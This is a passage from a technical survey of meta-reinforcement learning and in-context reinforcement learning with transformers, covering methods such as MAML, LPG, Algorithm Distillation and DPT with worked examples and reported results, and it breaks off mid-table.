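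This is the total loss after one gradient step on each task. In RL, the agent plays some episodes of a task with weights $\theta$, takes a REINFORCE step to new weights $\theta'$, and plays again. TRPO then uses the second set of episodes from many tasks to improve $\theta$.

The starting point with the lowest loss after a gradient step can be far from the one with the lowest loss before it. Suppose $\theta$ is a single number, task A has the loss $\theta^2/2$ and task B has the loss $9(\theta-1)^2/2$, so the best values are 0 for A and 1 for B. With a step size of 0.1, one gradient step removes 10% of the error in A and 90% of the error in B. Ordinary training on both tasks together would settle at 0.9, because B's loss is steeper. MAML settles at 0.1, because one step removes most of the error in B. From 0.1, one step leads to 0.09 in A or 0.91 in B, close to the best value in both cases.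 From 0.9, one step in A only reaches 0.81.

The meta-gradient includes the second derivative of the loss, because the slope at the start determines the step. Omitting it saves computation but changes the answer, and in the example MAML would then settle at 0.5. On a standard image classification test, Finn and colleagues found that omitting second derivatives made the network computation about a third faster and made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 48.1% without them and 48.7% with them.

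MAML's clearest RL result comes from a simulated two-legged robot, the half-cheetah, which has to run either forwards or backwards. The observations don't include the required direction, so no starting policy can do well in both tasks. MAML's average return was −51 before any update, 293 after one gradient step on 20 episodes, and 316 after three steps. Ordinary pretraining on both directions did much worse. However, the robot had practised both directions during meta-training, so one step was enough to pick out a familiar task, but the test didn't measure whether the robot could learn an unfamiliar one.

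### Settings tuned during training

MAML leaves the discount factor and the other settings for people to choose. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, adjusted two of them while the agent was learning. Their agent's target is the $\lambda$-return, which mixes the next value estimate with the rewards that follow:

$$g_t = r_t + \gamma\left[(1-\lambda)V(s_{t+1}) + \lambda g_{t+1}\right]$$

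Here $\lambda$ plays the same role as in TD($\lambda$). Let $\eta$ stand for the settings, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$. The agent updates its weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ using some experience, then measures the performance $J'$ of the new weights on different experience. The chain rule gives the meta-gradient:

$$\frac{\partial J'}{\partial\eta} = \frac{\partial J'}{\partial\theta'}\,\frac{d\theta'}{d\eta}$$

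The corridor robot's earlier update bootstrapped immediately, so it is a case with $\lambda=0$. With a step size of 0.1, it used cell 4's estimate of 0.8 to raise cell 3's estimate from 0.5 to 0.522. A slightly higher discount factor $\gamma$ would have raised cell 3's estimate more, by $0.1\times0.8=0.08$ per unit of $\gamma$. On its next run, the robot collects a return of 0.9 from cell 3, so the new estimate is 0.378 too low. The derivative of the squared error with respect to $\gamma$ is $-2\times0.378\times0.08$, or about −0.06, so the outer loop raises $\gamma$. The higher discount factor compensates here for estimates that are still too low, which suggests why the best setting can change during training.

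A person has to choose the discount factor used to measure performance and keep it fixed, because otherwise the agent could change the measure along with the setting. When the agent changes its own discount, the value estimates it learned under the old one become wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the network the current settings as an extra input so that it could learn values for different discounts.

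They tested the method on 57 Atari games with IMPALA, a large-scale actor-critic system. The table shows median scores as a percentage of human level. Episodes began either from positions human players had reached or after a few idle actions.

| Start of episode | Chosen discount | Both settings fixed | $\gamma$ learned | $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human position | 0.99 | 144% | 233% | 222% |
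| Human position | 0.995 | 212% | 268% | 293% |
| Idle actions | 0.99 | 192% | 281% | 243% |
| Idle actions | 0.995 | 257% | 276% | 288% |

Learning the discount improved the score in every row, though raising it by hand from 0.99 to 0.995 achieved much of the possible gain. Without the settings as an extra input, the agent with a learned discount scored 183% from human starting positions, well below IMPALA's 212% with a fixed discount.

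This outer loop works within a single task, so the search for good settings starts again for each game and produces no algorithm to use elsewhere. In a follow-up paper, *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online*, Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues (2020) replaced the formula for the target with a recurrent network that processes rewards, discounts and value estimates in reverse order.

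### Learned losses

A loss is easier to transfer than a policy. Hand-written losses such as PPO's are used to train both Atari players and walking robots, so a learned loss might also work on new tasks. *Evolved Policy Gradients* (EPG; Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used evolution to find such a loss. In EPG, a small network computes the loss from the agent's last 512 or 1,024 steps, and the agent learns by gradient descent on that loss.

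The outer loop needs only the final return $F(\eta)$ of an agent trained with the loss parameters $\eta$. It adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to the parameters, trains agents from scratch, and estimates the direction of improvement from

$$\nabla_\eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(\eta+\sigma\varepsilon)\right] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(\eta+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\right]$$

where $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. Changes that produced better agents get more weight. Each outer update tried 64 versions of the loss on four agents each. A random loss teaches an agent nothing, so Houthooft and colleagues began with PPO's loss and gradually replaced it with the learned one.

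The finished loss trained agents faster than PPO on the families of tasks it had evolved for. In several of these families, it didn't receive the reward as an input. If every training task rewards a robot for hopping forwards, the loss can measure an agent's progress from its movements alone. This speeds up learning but also makes the loss specific to those tasks.

A four-legged robot had to reach targets on its left after meta-training only with targets on its right. New agents trained with EPG's loss learned to go left. The RL² agent kept walking the wrong way, and so did the MAML agent after one gradient step. Ten steps helped MAML, but it still learned far more slowly than EPG. Moving the targets to the other side is only a small change, though, and Houthooft and colleagues thought it unlikely that a loss learned for this robot would work for Space Invaders.

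EPG was also very expensive. For one robot-arm task, each of 256 parallel workers needed about 196 million steps, which comes to 50 billion in total. Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives*, got by with 12 million by using gradients. Their method, MetaGenRL, also trains a critic $Q$ with the ordinary TD error. For an agent that outputs an action $\pi_\theta(s)$ directly, the meta-gradient is

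$$\nabla_\eta\,Q\big(s,\pi_{\theta'}(s)\big),\qquad \theta' = \theta - \nabla_\theta L_\eta$$

An update on the learned loss $L_\eta$ changes the agent's weights, which changes its action, and the critic estimates how much better the new action is. The outer loop can therefore use replayed data to improve the loss after every update, without waiting for an agent to finish training. Twenty agents in different environments shared one loss.

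Kirsch and colleagues then used the loss to train new agents on tasks left out of meta-training. They meta-trained on the half-cheetah and a lunar lander and tested on Hopper, a one-legged robot. They also meta-trained on the half-cheetah and Hopper and tested on the lander. The table gives average returns. DDPG and TD3 are hand-designed actor-critic methods for continuous actions.

| Method | Hopper | Lunar lander |
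|---|---|---|
| MetaGenRL | 2,363 | 18 |
| EPG | 8 | −540 |
| RL² | 5 | −479 |
| PPO | 1,894 | 187 |
| DDPG/TD3 | 2,718 | 288 |

On Hopper, the learned loss beat PPO and came close to the best hand-designed method. It failed on the lander, and meta-training on two more robots lowered its score there to −148. The loss also depended on the critic's value estimates. When Kirsch and colleagues removed them from its inputs, new agents made no meaningful progress. MetaGenRL had learned how to use a value function, but people had chosen to include one and decided how to train it.

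### Learned Policy Gradient

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) removed that requirement. For every state, the agent in Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) outputs a policy $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ and a prediction vector $y_\theta(s)$ of 30 numbers that add up to 1. Nobody specifies what the vector should predict. Training the update rule, a recurrent network with parameters $\eta$, determines how the vector is used.

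The agent plays for 20 steps in each of 64 copies of its environment. The recurrent network then reads each sequence from the last step to the first, so that it has already processed what followed an action when it reaches that action. Besides the reward and the other inputs listed earlier, it receives the prediction vectors for the current and next states at each step. It outputs a number $\hat\pi$ and a target vector $\hat y$, and the agent changes its weights in the direction

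$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}\left[\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s) - \alpha_y\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y\big)\right]$$

Here $\hat\pi$ replaces the advantage used in actor-critic methods. The other term moves the prediction towards its target, with a weight of $\alpha_y$. The rule receives the action's probability rather than the state or the action itself, so it can train agents with any kind of observation and any number of actions.

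The outer loop applies a policy gradient to the rule's parameters. After $N$ updates the agent has weights $\theta_N$, which depend on $\eta$ through every update, and

$$\Delta\eta \propto \mathbb{E}\left[G\,\nabla_\eta\log\pi_{\theta_N}(a|s)\right]$$

where $G$ is the return. In practice Oh and colleagues used an actor-critic version. The value function in it only reduced noise in the meta-gradient, and the rule had no access to it.

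Finding a use for the predictions is hard because they don't affect behaviour at first. They become useful only if $\hat y$ gives them a consistent meaning and $\hat\pi$ also comes to depend on them. Training was unstable until Oh and colleagues added penalties for large targets and overconfident predictions. They also used a bandit algorithm to choose the step size and $\alpha_y$ separately for each environment. Removing any of these measures made the results worse.

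**Toy training environments.** Meta-training used 15 small environments, five of each of three kinds:

- Grid worlds with objects worth 1 or −1 in fixed places. The agent was a table with separate entries for each state.
- Grid worlds where the objects moved between episodes. These had too many states for a table, so the agent was a network.
- Chains where the agent's first action determined whether it received 1 or −1 at the end, from 5 to as many as 50 steps later. Some chains added random rewards along the way.

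The outer loop trained 960 agents in parallel for about 10 billion steps in total, which took 24 hours on a 16-core TPU, a type of chip for machine learning. On most of the 15 environments, LPG trained new agents better than A2C, a standard actor-critic method. A variant given a conventional value function, trained by TD($\lambda$), did much worse than LPG and no better overall than A2C. Letting LPG choose what to predict therefore improved the result, although it made meta-training harder.

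To test whether the predictions act like values, Oh and colleagues kept a good policy fixed in a new grid world and let the rule update only the predictions. Some of the 30 numbers became large near positive rewards, and these large numbers then spread to neighbouring states, as values do under TD learning.

They also trained a small network to calculate the true values from the predictions in many grid worlds, and tested it on others. At a discount factor of 0.995, which the rule had used, the network was almost as accurate as one given values learned by TD($\lambda$). At lower discount factors, down to 0.9, it was far more accurate. This is partly because the thirty numbers in a prediction can hold more information than the single value TD($\lambda$) provides. Predictions that started from different random values converged to nearly the same result, although LPG has no convergence proof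 like those for TD learning with a table.

The accuracy test shows that the predictions contain the values, but not that the rule uses them. The length of the training episodes is better evidence that it does. The recurrent network reads only 20 steps at a time, while many episodes lasted hundreds of steps and some lasted 2,000. To credit an action for a reward that comes more than 20 steps later, the rule has to pass the information back through the predictions. This is bootstrapping, so LPG seems to have rediscovered it.

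**Transfer to Atari.** Oh and colleagues then used the rule to train agents on 57 Atari games from screen images. The agents exceeded human scores on 14 of them. A2C was better overall, but the agents learned faster than A2C on a few games, such as Tutankham. They were slow on Breakout and got stuck with a poor policy on Yars' Revenge. Performance on Atari improved with the number of toy environments, and the chains with delayed rewards helped most.

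The transfer to Atari was not fully automatic. Oh and colleagues chose the rule and its settings based on results in Breakout and Boxing, and they added a hand-designed baseline that estimates the average $\hat\pi$ in each state and subtracts it. Even so, it is remarkable that a rule learned in mostly tabular worlds could train a convolutional network to play Atari at all.

### How the methods compare

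The table's estimate of the resources MAML uses is for the half-cheetah, and it assumes that the agent plays as many episodes after each update as before it.

| Method | What people fix | Cost of meta-training | Results on unlike tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | The update rule and all its settings | Up to 160 million steps | Went the wrong way in EPG's test, then improved slowly |
| Meta-gradient RL | Everything except $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ | No extra game frames | None, because it tunes each game separately |
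| EPG | The inputs to the loss and the optimiser | 50 billion steps for one family of tasks | Worked for the same robot with targets on the other side |
| MetaGenRL | The critic, its TD update and the inputs to the loss | 12 million steps | Worked on Hopper but not on the lander |
| LPG | The form of the update, its inputs and the optimiser | 10 billion steps | Above human level on 14 of 57 Atari games, below A2C overall |

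The step counts are only a rough guide to computation, since a step in a small grid world takes far less of it than a step in a robot simulator. Transfer seems to depend on how much information the learned part can get about its training tasks. LPG, which never receives the state and was trained on 15 varied environments, transferred furthest. EPG's loss reads the state directly and was trained on one family of tasks at a time, and it transferred only to tasks close to that family.

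### The truncation problem

LPG's meta-gradient should in principle run through an agent's whole life. Let $f$ be the change in the weights at each update. The effect of the rule on the weights then builds up as

$$\frac{d\theta_{k+1}}{d\eta} = \left(I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_k}\right)\frac{d\theta_k}{d\eta} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial\eta}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The last term is the direct effect of the latest update. The term before it carries forward the effects of all earlier updates, because a change in the weights also changes every update that follows.

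The usual way to compute this, backpropagation, works from the last update to the first and requires the intermediate results of each one. LPG's training agents each trained for 1 million to 30 million steps. If these totals cover all 64 copies of the environment, that is about 780 to 23,000 updates. For an agent with a million weights, storing the weights after each of 23,000 updates would take 92 gigabytes, not counting the network's activations. Meta-training ran 960 agents at once.

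Working forwards avoids this storage, but requires a derivative of every weight with respect to every learned parameter. These derivatives are manageable for two settings such as $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, but for LPG's recurrent network, with about 270,000 parameters, they would take up over a terabyte per agent.

Researchers therefore truncate the calculation. LPG's meta-gradient covers only five updates at a time, and Xu and colleagues counted only the immediate effect of each update. Truncation makes the calculation feasible, but it favours changes that improve the return quickly. If an update leads an LPG agent to explore, and exploring lowers its return for five updates before raising it, the meta-gradient treats the update as harmful.

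Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, analysed the effect on step sizes. A small example of the kind they studied is the loss $\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12(0.01y^2)$. It describes a valley with steep sides in the $x$ direction and a gentle slope along $y$. Learning starts at $x=0$ and $y=10$, where the loss is 0.5, and each gradient for $x$ contains random noise with a variance of 1. After one update with step size $\alpha$, the expected loss is

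$$\tfrac12\alpha^2 + \tfrac12(1-0.01\alpha)^2$$

The noise causes the first term, and the second is what remains of the slope. The best step size for a single update is about 0.01. Over 1,000 updates, the best constant step size is about 0.18, which reduces the loss to 0.06, while a step size of 0.01 leaves it at 0.41. Small steps reduce the loss from noise at once, but progress along the valley takes hundreds of updates to show, so an outer loop with a short horizon chooses step sizes that are far too small. Wu and colleagues found that on standard datasets, even a horizon of 100 updates led to step sizes that were too small by several orders of magnitude.

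Their experiments were in supervised learning. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (2022) confirmed experimentally that in RL, longer horizons reduce the bias but make the meta-gradient noisier. Kirsch and colleagues had seen something similar with MetaGenRL, which performed worse when the meta-gradient went through five updates instead of one.

Removing the truncation doesn't always help much. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) tested this on supervised tasks, with training runs short enough to differentiate in full. The full calculation clearly improved results on small datasets, but on Fashion-MNIST, a larger set of clothing images, it did about as well as short-horizon methods. The paper suggests that on harder problems the outer loop gets stuck in equally good local optima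 with or without the bias from truncation.

Evolution avoids differentiating through the updates, so EPG could score each loss by the final return after thousands of steps, but its horizon was still finite. Houthooft and colleagues evolved a loss for a hopping robot over 128 policy updates, then used it to train new agents for 1,536. The new agents' returns declined after the 128th update and eventually collapsed. This did not happen when some of the agents in meta-training started from policies that earlier agents had learned, which exposed the loss to later stages of training.

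## 2022 to 2026: transformers that learn new tasks in context

RL² has to fit what it learns about a task into a hidden state of fixed size, whereas a transformer keeps the history itself in its input, called the context, as a sequence of tokens that hold states, actions and rewards. Its attention layers let each token draw information from the others, and more of it from those that match it well. As in RL², the network's weights stay fixed during a new task. The name "in-context RL" comes from language models, which can pick up a task from a few examples in their prompt.

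The main training methods differ in whether the learning signal comes from another algorithm's behaviour, a list of best actions, or reward.

### Imitating a learning algorithm

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to copy an RL algorithm at work. Algorithm Distillation (AD) has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary RL agent from scratch on each of many tasks, and save everything it observed, did and received, from its first clumsy episode to its last.
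2. Cut out stretches of these histories that cover several episodes, and train a transformer to predict each action from what came before it.
3. Put the transformer into a new task with an empty context, let it act, and add each step to the context.

The loss is the one used in ordinary imitation learning:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_n\sum_t \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)}\,\big|\,h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

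where $n$ counts the tasks, $h$ is the history so far and $o$ is the latest observation. Only the data are unusual. The agent in a learning history tends to act a little better in each episode than in the ones before. To predict its actions well, the transformer has to output a slightly better policy than the one in its context. On a new task its own improved actions then enter the context, and the next prediction improves on those.

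Two comparisons support this explanation. In the first, the same transformer trained only on expert episodes, which contain no improvement, failed to learn new tasks in most settings. In the second, which varied the context length, learning first appeared when the context held about one episode, and near-optimal learning required two to four episodes.

Most of the tests used dark rooms, grids in which the agent observes its own position but not the goal's. In one version, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Each could be in any of 81 cells, which gives 6,561 possible tasks. Training covered fewer than 2,000 of them, but AD still came close to the best possible score. In the dark rooms, AD matched an RL² agent that had trained for a billion steps. In a water maze, where the agent received images, it came within 13% of RL².

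In an experiment with a ten-armed bandit, the rewards favoured odd-numbered arms 95% of the time during training and even-numbered arms 95% of the time during testing. AD did nearly as well as UCB, the algorithm it had learned to imitate, while RL² failed to adapt. RL² probably failed because it was trained to maximise reward, and neglecting the even-numbered arms increased reward during training. UCB tries every arm regardless of the odds, and AD had learned to do the same.

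AD also learned from fewer steps than the algorithm it copied. In the dark rooms, the source algorithm was A3C, the parallel actor-critic method, with 100 copies of the agent sharing what they learned. Each copy's record therefore showed rapid improvement, and AD reproduced that pace with a single agent. When the source had only one copy, Laskin and colleagues got a similar effect by keeping only every tenth episode, so that the training data showed ten episodes' worth of progress from one episode to the next. The source algorithms still reached slightly higher final scores.

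### Predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, left out the learning histories. They trained their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) as follows:

1. Draw a task and collect some transitions from it, for instance by acting at random.
2. Pick a state in the same task and work out the best action there.
3. Train the transformer to predict that action from the state and the transitions.

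On a new task, DPT starts with no transitions, draws each action from its predicted probabilities, and adds every finished episode to its context.

DPT explores even though its training doesn't reward exploration. Consider the two-armed bandit with payment probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Each arm is the best one in half of the training tasks, so with an empty context, the prediction with the lowest loss gives each arm a probability of 0.5. If the first pull is left and it pays, left is the best arm in 90% of the tasks with that history. DPT then pulls left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, and the probability of pulling the better arm moves closer to 1 as evidence accumulates.

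This is Thompson sampling, and the version for MDPs is called posterior sampling. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) breaks it into three implicit steps: the transformer forms a probability distribution over tasks from its context, draws one task from it, and acts optimally for that task. Lee and colleagues proved that DPT behaves identically to posterior sampling if the transformer fits its training distribution exactly and the policy that collected the transitions used no information about the task beyond the data. Expert data break the second condition, because an expert taking an action often is itself evidence that the action is good.

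For tasks with several steps, the proof also requires a change to the training. Suppose the robot in the corridor doesn't know which end has the dock. With posterior sampling, it picks an end and gets there in two moves. With plain DPT, it draws a new direction in every cell, because the transformer's context doesn't change until the episode ends. The robot can therefore turn back, and it needs four moves on average to reach either end. In the modified version, the transformer also receives the states and actions of the current episode and treats those actions as optimal. After going left once, the robot continues as if the dock were on the left. Lee and colleagues used the plain version in their experiments and describe it as a convenient approximation.

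The proof leads to a limit on DPT's regret, the total return it loses compared with the best policy. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps in tasks with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the expected regret is at most of the order

$$C\,H^{3/2}\,S\sqrt{AK}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The loss per episode thus shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$. $C$ is the largest ratio between a task's probability in testing and its probability in training. If a test task could never have come up in training, $C$ is infinite and the limit says nothing.

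Posterior sampling also falls short of Bayes-optimal behaviour. After the left arm has given one reward, a Bayes-optimal learner is certain to pull it again, for an expected reward of 0.82. DPT pulls it again with probability 0.9, so its expected reward is $0.9\times0.82+0.1\times0.18$, or about 0.76. In the eleven-armed bandit from the RL² experiments, a DPT that fitted its training data exactly would never pull the arm that reveals the target, for the same reason that Thompson sampling doesn't.

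DPT did well on small tasks. On five-armed bandits, it matched UCB and Thompson sampling. On bandits where a few hidden features determine all the rewards, it nearly matched an algorithm that is given those features, although DPT's training data came from Thompson sampling, which does not use them. In a dark room with goals it had never seen, it used randomly collected data with an average total reward of 1.1 to produce a policy that scored 61.5. When it started without data, it learned faster than AD and finished with a higher score than RL², though RL² had only four episodes to adapt and DPT had up to 40.

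DPT's main drawback is that it requires knowing the best actions in every training task. Lee and colleagues relaxed this requirement by training a PPO agent on each task and using its actions as labels, which worked about as well as using the best actions. Still, a hand-designed algorithm has to solve each training task before the transformer can learn from it.

### Reward over a very large task space

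*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), a memory-based meta-RL agent. Like RL², AdA is trained on reward, so it doesn't need solved tasks, but it uses a transformer as its memory and trains on a much wider range of tasks.

The tasks come from XLand 2.0, which generates 3D worlds automatically. Each task consists of a world, a game that sets the goal, and sometimes other players. The agent receives a reward only if it satisfies the goal. "Production rules" determine what happens when certain objects meet. For example, two objects might turn into a third. In some tasks, the agent has to experiment to find out how to make the object it needs. Others require it to use tools or divide the work with a partner. As in RL², the agent's memory carries over between the episodes of a trial, so it can use the results of earlier experiments.

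In such a large space, many tasks are far too easy or too hard for the agent at any given time. If every attempt at a task earns the same return, no action has an advantage over any other, so the policy gradient provides no learning signal. AdA therefore trains with an automatic curriculum that favours tasks at the edge of the agent's current ability and moves to harder ones as the agent improves.

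According to the paper, AdA adapts to unfamiliar tasks about as quickly as human players. This is a much stronger result than those from dark rooms, since the tasks are three-dimensional and require experimentation. But the comparison covers only the time spent on the new task. AdA had practised on an enormous number of XLand tasks beforehand, and the test tasks followed the same general rules. The human players had a lifetime of other experience. So the result shows fast learning within a broad family of tasks, but not how AdA would do outside XLand.

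### Vintix II

DPT's first tests used bandits and simple navigation. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (April 2026) applied DPT to 209 training tasks from ten domains, including walking robots, dexterous hands, driving, and the heating and cooling of buildings. They took a trained controller for each task, added varying amounts of noise to its actions to get data of mixed quality, and labelled each state with the action the controller would have taken. The dataset has 710 million steps, and the transformer has 928 million parameters.

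Most of these tasks have continuous actions, which a list of probabilities can't cover. Vintix II uses flow matching, which starts from random noise and moves it in small steps towards an action. Different starting noise can end in different actions, so a car that can pass an obstacle on either side goes left on some draws and right on others. A network that predicts one average action with some spread around it doesn't work well here, because averaging left and right would steer the car into the obstacle.

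Polubarov and colleagues held back 46 tasks for testing. They scaled scores so that 0% matches a random policy and 100% matches the controller that provided the labels. With 2,500 steps of demonstrations in its context, Vintix II scored 102% on unseen driving tasks, 100% on the ControlGym control problems, and 92% and 78% on two sets of building-management tasks. On five unseen robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, it beat the first Vintix, which had used AD, by 63%.

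A context full of expert demonstrations tests imitation more than reinforcement learning. The agent has to learn by trial and error only if it starts with an empty context. Without demonstrations, Vintix II did about as well as it had with them in eight of the ten domains, but it did worse on Meta-World and the two-handed robot tasks. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that its exploration is still limited. It is also unclear how much the agent learns during a task. In seven domains, increasing the demonstrations from 500 steps to 4,000 barely changed the scores. Either a few hundred steps were enough, or much of the skill was already in the weights.

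Vintix II has separate input and output networks for each domain, a group of tasks that share the same sensors and controls. It therefore can't be used in a domain with new sensors or controls, and all 46 test tasks came from the ten training domains. The dataset is also small for the model, with fewer than one step per parameter, while work on language models suggests about 20 tokens per parameter.

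### When the task changes

In a fixed task, more context generally means more evidence. If the task changes, some of that evidence becomes misleading. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys this problem. The change can affect the rewards, the effects of actions, or what the sensors report. It may be sudden or gradual, and an old situation can return, which makes old experience useful again.

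In the 0.9/0.1 bandit, old evidence can keep an agent on the wrong arm for many pulls. Suppose an agent that assumes a fixed task has pulled the left arm until its evidence for left reaches $d = 20$, which takes about 25 pulls. If the arms then swap, each further pull of the left arm lowers $d$ by 0.8 on average, so the agent needs about 25 more pulls before it tries the right arm. An agent that counts only its last ten pulls would switch after about five, but it would also forget everything it had learned earlier and have to start again if an old situation came back.

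Run and Ding argue that the usual tests can't detect this weakness. An agent that plays 950 good episodes and then 50 bad ones after a change still has a high average return. Tests on held-out tasks also miss the weakness if each task stays the same throughout. They recommend measuring how quickly the agent recovers after a change and how much outdated context harms its performance.

### What attention layers can compute

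These experiments show what the agents do, but not how they do it. Several proofs show that attention can carry out familiar RL updates. The simplest ones concern linear attention. Each token $i$ has a key $k_i$, which the layer compares with a query $q$, and some content $c_i$, which it passes on. (The usual name for the content is "value", which would be confusing here.) The layer adds up the contents, each multiplied by how well its key matches the query:

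$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i\,(k_i\cdot q)$$

Compare this with a TD update for a linear value estimate $\hat V(s) = w\cdot x(s)$. Averaged over $n$ transitions with TD errors $\delta_i$, the update adds $\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i\delta_i\,x(s_i)$ to the weights. The estimate for a particular state $s$ therefore changes by

$$\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i \delta_i\,\big(x(s_i)\cdot x(s)\big)$$

The two expressions match if the key is the features of a visited state, the query is the features of $s$, and the content is the TD error times $\alpha$. A stack of $L$ layers can thus perform $L$ TD updates, one per layer.

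Suppose the context holds the robot's move from cell 4 into the dock, with a reward of 1, and its earlier move from cell 3 to cell 4, with a reward of 0. Each cell has its own feature, so keys match only for the same cell. If all estimates start at zero and each update goes all the way to its target, the first layer gives cell 4 a value of 1 and the second gives cell 3 a value of 0.9, without any change to the transformer's weights. The number of layers limits how many moves back a reward can affect the estimates, as the number of sweeps does in value iteration.

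Practical transformers use softmax attention, which turns the matches into positive weights that sum to 1. In *Beyond Linear Attention*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) constructed parameters that make such a network perform a form of TD too. Each state's estimate moves by a weighted average of the TD errors, with more weight on errors from similar states. They proved that the estimates approach the true values as the context and the number of layers grow, provided more than $(1+\gamma)/2$ of each state's attention falls on visits to that same state. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is 95%. The condition is sufficient and may not be necessary, but where it holds, the network works almost like a table and generalises little between states.

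*One for All* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used a related construction to explain transfer between domains. A non-linear attention layer has a built-in measure of how similar two states are. The same transformer weights can evaluate policies in several domains if one such measure suits the value functions of them all, but transfer can fail if it doesn't. The construction also adds the same constant error to every state's value.

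All of this concerns estimating the value of a fixed policy. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, showed that a single linear layer can also perform Sarsa and actor-critic updates, which improve the policy. In the Sarsa version, each step of experience becomes a token that contains the features $\phi_i$ of the current state and action, the discounted features $\gamma\phi_i^+$ of the next pair, and the reward $r_i$. One more token contains the current weights $w$ of the value estimate. The layer turns that last token into the query $(-w, w, 1)$, and matching it with a step of experience gives

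$$(\phi_i,\ \gamma\phi_i^+,\ r_i)\cdot(-w,\ w,\ 1) = r_i + \gamma\,w\cdot\phi_i^+ - w\cdot\phi_i$$

The right-hand side is the Sarsa error. With $\alpha\phi_i$ as the content, the layer outputs exactly the change Sarsa would make to $w$. Ordinary code then uses the new $w$ to choose actions, collects the next 20 steps and calls the transformer again. This is close to a neural update rule, because the network takes one set of weights and returns their replacement.

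The input to the actor-critic version must also include the gradient of the policy's log-probabilities, which ordinary code calculates in advance. When Liang and Lai supplied only the raw policy features, the trained transformer no longer reproduced the exact update.

*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats DPT as a special case of a supervised training scheme in which one algorithm collects the data and another supplies the actions to imitate. He and colleagues report that the paper proves transformers can carry out UCB and Thompson sampling.

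### From possible weights to trained agents

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training may still not find them, as happened to RL² on bandits with 50 arms.

Liang and Lai also proved a convergence result, which they believe is the first for in-context RL. They train the layer to imitate a teacher: for each batch of experience, the loss is the squared difference between the layer's output and the weights Sarsa would produce. If training starts close enough to a correct solution, gradient descent with infinitely small steps reaches a correct solution, and the loss falls exponentially. The proof assumes that:

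- features, rewards and value weights stay within fixed limits;
- the training tasks are varied enough that no part of the layer's weights goes untested;
- errors in the layer's two weight matrices don't cancel each other out too strongly;
- the parts of the matrices that play no role in the solution start at zero where they could interfere.

In experiments, the result held more widely than the proof guarantees. Liang and Lai started the important weights at small random values and trained on 5,000 random MDPs with nine states and four actions. The layer's weights came to match the predicted pattern almost perfectly. On 100 new MDPs, the returns stayed close to those of actual Sarsa and actor-critic updates. The Sarsa layer also found the shortest safe path on a cliff-walking task unlike its training tasks. But a single head of standard softmax attention did not match the teacher.

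The teacher provides the correct update every time, so neither the proof nor the experiments show that training on reward would lead to Sarsa. Xie and colleagues come closer to that question by training the network to estimate values accurately, without showing it an update rule. They proved that the TD weights are among the best possible solutions for such a loss, and similar weights emerged in their experiments. This explains why training could naturally produce TD, though the proof doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will reach those weights.

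For large agents, the only evidence comes from behaviour. Polubarov and colleagues gave Vintix II the same observation with different amounts of context, from none to 500 steps of demonstrations, and sampled 100 actions for each amount. The actions varied widely with no context and grew more alike as context was added, as they would under posterior sampling. However, any agent that grows more certain with evidence would show this pattern. To establish that Vintix II uses posterior sampling, or TD, researchers would have to locate the calculation in its 16 layers and show that altering it changes the agent's choices as expected under that algorithm.

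### The limit set by context length

An agent that learns in context can use only the experience that fits in its context. In a standard transformer every token attends to every other, so doubling the history roughly quadruples the computation. Laskin and colleagues chose tasks with short episodes for this reason, and they name long episodes as AD's main limitation. Vintix II keeps only the most recent 4,096 steps. That covers about 40 episodes of Meta-World, but less than five minutes of an Atari game at the rate DQN chose actions. DQN trained for over 900 hours on each game, and its weights could retain something from all of that play.

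In October 2026, Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much context TD learning actually needs to evaluate a fixed policy. The first saving comes from replacing the raw transitions with averages: the average reward $\hat r$ in each state and the observed frequencies $\hat P$ of moving from one state to another. Starting from zero, $L$ rounds of TD on the whole batch then give the values

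$$\hat V_L = \hat r + \gamma\hat P\hat r + (\gamma\hat P)^2\hat r + \dots + (\gamma\hat P)^{L-1}\hat r$$

Each term is a list with one number per state. The second saving is possible when some of these lists are combinations of others. For example, if the next state were always completely random, the second list would have the same number in every position, and all later lists would be multiples of it. Two lists would be enough for any number of states. Zhao and colleagues proved that, if one fixed linear map converts the tokens into values, the smallest context that reproduces every round exactly has one token per independent list.

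They measured the memory for a task with 24 states, 2,000 transitions and 30 rounds of TD, where 12 lists were independent:

| What the context holds | Memory |
|---|---|
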